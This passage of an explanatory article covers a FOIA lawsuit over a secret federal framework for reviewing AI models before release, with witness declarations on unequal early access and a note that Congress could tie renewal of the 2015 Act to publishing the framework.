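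A redacted framework might plausibly disclose the definition of a covered model, the steps and deadlines of the review, who makes the decisions, the criteria for trusted partners and any way to challenge a refusal. The agencies could black out the scores that trigger a review, the test tasks and the security arrangements. Intelligence agencies redact documents in this way. In a 2025 case that the Justice Department summarises, the director of national intelligence's office withheld only portions of a letter from two senators about a classified report, and the CIA had already released a redacted copy.

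FOIA lets a judge read disputed records in private. With a seven-page framework, that would take less time than reading the arguments about it.

### Companies that cannot read the rules

Protect Democracy filed six declarations with its suit and quoted them at length in its brief. Tom Chavez, an investor who was about to finance two new AI companies, said that a secret regime favours established firms because start-ups have no government relations departments or seats in private meetings. Rothrock described the same problem from a customer's perspective. About 100 organisations reportedly receive early access, and Legion does not know whether its competitors are among them or how to apply.

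Suppose two firms sell software that checks hospital networks for security holes. One is a trusted partner and spends several weeks building its product on a new model while the other waits for general release. The second firm might accept the delay if it knew that the first had met a stricter security standard, which it could then try to meet too. If the criteria are secret, it cannot know what standard to meet or whether its rival was chosen for its security or its connections. Justin Hendrix, editor of the nonprofit news site Tech Policy Press, said the site wanted to investigate whether access had favoured insiders but lacked the basic facts to do so.

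Griff Bohm, who invests in companies that test AI systems and certify their safety, supports reviewing models before release but objects to keeping the framework secret. He said that investors can put a price on a burdensome rule but not on one they cannot read, and that testing firms would build their products around the government's specification if they had it. Josh Becker, a California state senator, said that legislators could not make a pending state bill on AI standards fit a federal framework they were not allowed to see.

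These witnesses wanted the plaintiff to win, and most of the harm they described was predicted. Only Rothrock described a loss that had already happened, and the export directive caused it before the framework existed. Still, their main complaint about unequal treatment rests on facts that others have reported. Three of the largest developers helped edit the rules, while smaller competitors cannot see them.

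That also weakens a possible argument for secrecy, that developers who knew the rules could design a model to fall just short of the threshold. The companies most able to do this already have the framework, and keeping it from everyone else prevents outsiders from noticing if they do.

Some critics want the government to publish the criteria even if test results remain classified. A fellow featured in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* proposes published criteria for trusted partners and independent assessment of models. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September a coalition from the left and the right was calling for the whole framework to be published.

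### Where the dispute stood in November

On 6 November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions among the documents it had reviewed. The refusal came a month after the date by which Protect Democracy wanted an answer. Meanwhile, developers had released several new models, so even a complete victory would come too late for anyone who needed the rules in September.

Congress has a more direct way to obtain them, because GOLD EAGLE depends on the 2015 Act, which needs renewing. When Protect Democracy sued, the House had approved a ten-year extension in its annual defence bill, and the Senate had passed a stopgap that would keep the law in force until 11 December 2026. Congress could make a longer renewal conditional on publication of the clearinghouse's terms, its legal authority and the review framework.
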